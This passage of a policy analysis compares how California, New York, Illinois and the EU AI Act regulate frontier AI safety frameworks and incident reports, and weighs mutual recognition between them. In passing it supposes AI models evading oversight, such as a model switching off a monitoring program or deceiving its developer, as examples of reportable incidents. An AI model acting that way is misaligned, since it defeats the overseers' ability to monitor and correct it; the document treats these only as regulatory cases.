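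Article 78 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries if it has an arrangement with them that guarantees adequate confidentiality. It is uncertain whether the Commission would make such an arrangement with a single US state, and a federal agency would be the more usual partner. California and Illinois can already send their reports to the federal government, so a federal agency could in principle relay reports both ways between those states and the Commission.

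### The power to accept a foreign report

California, New York and Illinois would each have to amend their laws to accept foreign reports, because a state agency cannot add foreign documents to a clause limited to federal ones. The New York State Senate's text and the Illinois act also impose their duties in addition to those under other laws, so it would be hard to argue that a report to Brussels implicitly satisfies them.

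The state offices could take a more modest step under their existing powers. Each designs its own reporting mechanism, so each could let a developer attach its EU report and add the few details that state law requires. The developer would still file in every state and meet every deadline, but it would write most of the report once. The Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems is similarly meant to align incident monitoring with a common reporting framework from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

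The EU has slightly more flexibility. Under Article 55(2), a provider can rely on an approved code of practice to show compliance until a European harmonised standard is available. A provider that follows neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) says providers may use other appropriate methods. Article 55(2) does not prevent a provider from basing those methods on another country's rules.

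Suppose a developer that has not signed the Code tells the Commission that it will handle incidents under its New York procedures. It would have to extend them to harms that New York leaves out, such as a single death from bad medical advice, and add the corrective measures that Article 55 requires in a report. The Commission might then accept New York's 72-hour deadline for most incidents and a short first report, with details to follow.

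But the developer could not offer a report to New York as the alternative means. Article 55(1) requires providers to report to the AI Office, and Article 55(2) concerns how they show that they have met that duty. The developer can propose a different procedure or format, but the AI Office must still get the report.

The route also covers one company at a time, unlike the CFTC's decisions on foreign capital rules. If the Commission accepted one developer's New York procedures, a second developer would still have to show that its own procedures comply. Signing the Code is usually easier. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that signatories have a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than providers that prove compliance in other ways.

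## Could framework publication be recognized as well, or only together with incident reporting?

A developer that signs the EU Code must also write a Safety and Security Framework, the European counterpart of the frontier AI frameworks that the three states require. If California accepted the European document, the developer could stop maintaining a second one for the state. But a single framework published on a website can satisfy several regulators at once, while a developer has to send an incident report to each office separately. Recognition would therefore remove more duplication in incident reporting.

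### What a framework must contain

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten topics. A large developer must describe its approach to:

- using national, international and industry standards;
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities;
- reducing the risks it finds;
- reviewing those measures before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
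- using outside assessors;
- updating the framework;
- securing unreleased model weights;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- internal governance;
- managing risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight.

Illinois and New York both copied the list almost word for word, but the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California's statute requires them only to describe how they approach it. A promise to consult outside experts when appropriate might be enough in California but too vague for New York. Ziosi and colleagues include the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California must make early, so the gap could close.

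The EU Code requires much of the same content in different terms. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires a framework to define tiers of risk and describe the safeguards the developer would need at each tier. The framework must also estimate when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has already reached, which no state requires. The Code covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and also large-scale manipulation, a kind of societal risk that CSIS found the state laws leave out.

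| | Three states | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| What the public receives | The framework, with redactions | A summary, in some cases |
| What the authority receives | The public version | The unredacted framework, within five business days |
| Review | At least once a year | At least once a year, covering both the framework's adequacy and the developer's adherence to it |
| Changes | Publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Record every change in a log with a version number and date |
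| Outside checks | Yearly audit in Illinois only | Outside evaluation of many models, but no yearly audit of the framework |
| Failure to follow the framework | Civil penalty | No separate penalty; the Commission can act if the developer has broken the AI Act |

The largest difference is in publication. Signatories to the Code must publish a summarized version of their framework only if, and to the extent, necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They can remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. CSIS lists publication among four obligations common to all nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks it compared, though it notes that developers may publish a redacted or summarized version. This slightly overstates the Code's requirement, because a signatory could conclude that no publication was necessary.

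The states allow redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and compliance with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it has removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A reader in California can therefore tell that material was removed, while a reader of a European summary may not know what the original covered.

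The AI Office, on the other hand, sees more than any state office. California and New York require developers to keep the unredacted framework but not to send it to the state. Illinois gives outside auditors access to the unredacted version, but the state agency receives only a redacted copy of the audit report. If a state accepted the EU's framework rule as written, the public would lose information, and so would the state office unless the AI Office agreed to share it.

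### One document or several

Most of the available evidence suggests that developers can use one framework in all three states. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the laws' definitions, requirements and enforcement as nearly identical. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) advises developers preparing for the Illinois law to check that the materials they wrote for California or New York are up to date, and does not suggest writing a new framework. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* predicts that many companies will follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are.

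These are predictions and legal advice, so they are weaker evidence than the frameworks themselves. Anthropic did publish a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it announced in December 2025 to meet SB 53 and other regulatory requirements. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, as a voluntary policy. The company thus separated its documents by whether the commitments were legally required, not by jurisdiction. This is only one example, but it suggests that the number of regulators is not the main reason to write more than one document.

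Anthropic's division has a good legal reason. Each state requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, so a developer can face a penalty for breaking an ambitious promise in it. A promise in a separate voluntary policy carries less legal risk, but still some, because the state laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them.

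A developer could use one framework for both the states and the EU by preparing two versions. Suppose it writes an 80-page framework that covers the ten state topics and everything in the Code, and six pages describe how it protects its model weights. It could send the full text to the AI Office and publish a version without those six pages, with a note explaining what it had removed. The published version would satisfy the states, assuming the redactions were justified, and would contain more than the summary that the Code requires.

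The additional work would be mostly drafting. The developer would have to explain how its European risk tiers relate to the states' definition of catastrophic risk, and decide where to put its policy on manipulation. The states define a framework as protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so a promise about election propaganda probably isn't enforceable under their laws, but a cautious lawyer would want the document to make that clear.

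A state can therefore recognize a framework most easily when the other regime's requirements are similar to its own, which is also when developers need recognition least. New York could accept a California framework with little risk, but the developer can already publish the same document in both states. Recognizing a European framework would save some work because it differs more, but those differences would also make a state hesitate to accept it.

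### Who enforces the promises

Developers write these promises themselves. The state laws specify what a framework must discuss, but not how dangerous a model may be before the developer has to stop. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey compared the three laws and defended this approach. Bailey considers mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow, and says it holds developers to their safety commitments.

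If that is right, enforcement is a large part of what the state contributes. Under the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, the Attorney General can penalize a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. Illinois and New York have similar provisions. The maximum penalties, which match those for unreported incidents, are $1 million in all three states, rising to $3 million for later violations in Illinois and New York. New York legislators reduced their state's maximums from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

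Suppose that in 2028 a developer breaks a promise to have a second team review each model before extensive internal use. If all three attorneys general sued, the maximum would be $3 million for a first violation. For a second, it would be $7 million:

1 + 3 + 3 = 7

For a company with annual revenue above $500 million, investigations by three states might be a greater burden than the penalties. Recognition could reduce that burden if two of the states agreed to leave enforcement to the third, but not if each state treated a breach of the recognized framework as a breach of its own law, as the SEC does with Canadian disclosure rules.

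The developer can also weaken a promise before breaking it. The state laws allow this as long as the developer publishes any material change and the reasons for it. Under the Code, the developer records the change and reasons in a log and gives the updated framework to the AI Office. If California accepted the European procedure without requiring publication, Californians might not know why the developer had removed a safeguard, even though the AI Office would.

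California's Attorney General needs to show only that a company did not do what it had promised. Breaking a framework is not a separate violation of the AI Act, so the Commission would have to show that the developer had failed in a duty under the Act, such as the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. If a state handed enforcement to the Commission, the case would be harder to prove, but the penalty, which is small in California, would be much larger.

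### What incident reports need from frameworks

The argument for recognizing both duties together is that a state incident report contains little beyond a short description of what happened. Suppose a developer reports that a model switched off a monitoring program. The incident is worrying if that program was one of three independent safeguards and much worse if it was the only one, but an official would need to read the framework to know which was the case.

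The framework can also affect whether the developer files a report. A model's deception of its developer is a critical safety incident only if it shows materially greater catastrophic risk. To judge that, the developer needs an earlier risk estimate, and the natural one is the assessment it made using its framework's thresholds. If a state accepted a foreign framework with different thresholds, the developer would have no obvious baseline for the state's test.

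This dependence affects only part of the definition and is strongest for the deception category. The category for harm from a catastrophic risk uses the same concept as the framework, but an official can usually recognize a disaster that kills more than 50 people without consulting a framework. The categories for stolen weights and loss of control depend on whether someone was killed or injured.

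But frameworks, like Canadian prospectuses, are public, so someone can compare the two documents even if the developer files them with different authorities.

The states already accept some incident reports from developers that have not published a framework. Only large developers must publish frameworks, while every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents. For example, a small company that lost control of a frontier model it had trained would have to report this if someone died as a result, even if it had never published a framework.

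Illinois will also separate the two duties in 2027, when its incident rule applies but, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, its framework and audit duties do not. Illinois officials who want to compare an incident that year with a large developer's promises will have to read a framework the company published for California or New York. If they find this adequate, it will be good evidence that a regulator can understand an incident report without its own framework rule.

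Public access is limited, though, because developers are most likely to redact security details, which an official would need after a theft of model weights. California's own office has no automatic right to those details either, so sending the incident report to a federal agency would not make the comparison much worse. The AI Office would be better placed than any of the American authorities because it receives the unredacted framework.

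The other limit is timing. Suppose a developer makes a material change to its framework on April 20 and discovers a critical safety incident on May 3. New York would receive the incident report by May 6, but the developer would have until May 20 to publish the new framework. For those two weeks, an official could be comparing the incident with promises the company had already changed. The state laws also do not expressly require developers to keep old versions online. A simple remedy would be to require developers to identify in each incident report the version of the framework in force at the time, and to attach that version if it was no longer public.

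Transparency reports and Illinois's audits depend on frameworks more than incident reports do. Illinois requires auditors to describe any material deviation from the section that contains the framework duty and to assess the company's internal controls. An auditor could check whether a company had kept the promises in a European framework, but would need to know which country's rules applied to check whether the framework had the required contents. If Illinois recognized foreign frameworks, it would have to rewrite its audit duty at the same time.

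An incident report is less dependent on the framework than the SEC's linked records are on the capital rules they document. The report describes an event in ordinary language, so an official can learn something from it even if the framework follows another country's format.

### Recognizing incident reporting alone

Suppose California let a developer report incidents under the EU Code but still required a framework under state law. After amending the incident-response part of its framework, the developer would file one fewer report for each incident that both regimes cover.

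California would lose its direct source of information about those incidents. It would also lose evidence it needs to enforce the framework duty. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that two employees must approve any copying of model weights. A thief copies them with one employee's password and uses the model in an attack that injures someone. The developer reports the theft to the AI Office, and the report shows that the developer never required the second approval. California's Attorney General could still seek a penalty for the broken promise, but might not find out about it.

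New York's copy requirement largely solves this problem for federal reports. If a state required copies of foreign reports too, it could keep enforcing frameworks while letting another authority set the form and deadline of incident reports. It would still need its own reporting duty for deception.

### Recognizing frameworks alone

California could instead accept European frameworks and keep its own incident rule. Developers would still report incidents directly to the state under that rule. But if California also accepted the Code's publication rule, researchers, journalists and customers might have only a summary to read, or nothing. The state office would be in the same position, because under current law it reads the framework on the developer's website.

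The developer would save less work than it might expect. It would no longer have to write about the state's ten topics, but it would still have to apply the state's definition of catastrophic risk when deciding whether to report an incident. It would also have to summarize its risk assessments in a transparency report each time it released a new model. It would probably keep most of the analysis that went into its state framework but stop publishing it.

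SB 3444, the Illinois bill that named the EU code, might have left the state with neither a public framework nor an incident report to judge a developer by. Adding a duty to report incidents would have made it much safer to recognize frameworks.

A state could also accept a developer's EU framework but apply its own publication rule. The developer would have to publish the framework in full, except for redactions that state law allows, and add an annex on any topics that state law requires and the framework omits. Failing to follow the framework would still violate state law. The regulator would lose almost nothing, and the developer would not have to rewrite its policies under new headings.

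The state laws may already permit European headings and terminology, because they specify the topics a framework must cover but not its format. The Attorney General could provide most of the benefit of recognition, without new legislation, by publicly stating that these are acceptable. Few companies would need this, since the European Commission describes the Code's safety chapter as relevant only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models. A state could therefore reasonably read each company's framework instead of deciding whether the entire European regime is equivalent to its own.

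### Recognizing both as linked duties

Under a linked design, a developer would choose European rules for both frameworks and incident reports, or for neither. This would save the developer the most work, because its staff could use one set of risk tiers and one definition of an incident. The AI Office could compare each report with the unredacted framework, and the state would not have to interpret an incident report written in one regime's terms against a framework written in another's.

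The state would also give up the most. It would lose the full public text of the framework, direct incident reports, and early warning from reports of deception that has not yet caused harm. It would depend on the Commission for information about both frameworks and incidents, so it could receive less of both if the Commission read the AI Act narrowly.

California could protect itself by adding conditions, such as full publication, copies of incident reports and a separate state duty to report deception. But a developer could not apply the deception rule without the state's definition of catastrophic risk and some baseline for measuring it. The developer would then need much of the state framework again, and the two regimes would no longer be fully separate. California would also have less reason to insist that developers follow the European rules on framework publication and incident reporting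 together as it kept more of its own law.

Linking the two makes more sense if the federal law is modeled on the state ones. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the frontier provisions of the June 2026 House draft closely tracked the laws in California, New York and Illinois. If the federal framework used the same definition of catastrophic risk, a developer could follow both federal duties without changing its baseline for judging incidents. Illinois's requirement that a federal document include both incident reporting and audits would also be easier to defend if the federal law covered frameworks, because auditors would have a federal framework to check.

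A one-way link would be less restrictive. A state could recognize a foreign incident rule for developers that kept publishing a framework under the state's own law, since any authority that received the reports could read the framework online. It could then require developers relying on a foreign framework to send it their incident reports, or copies of them. A state that has accepted another jurisdiction's standard for managing risk needs a way to learn when that standard has failed, and incident reports are the most direct evidence it is likely to get.
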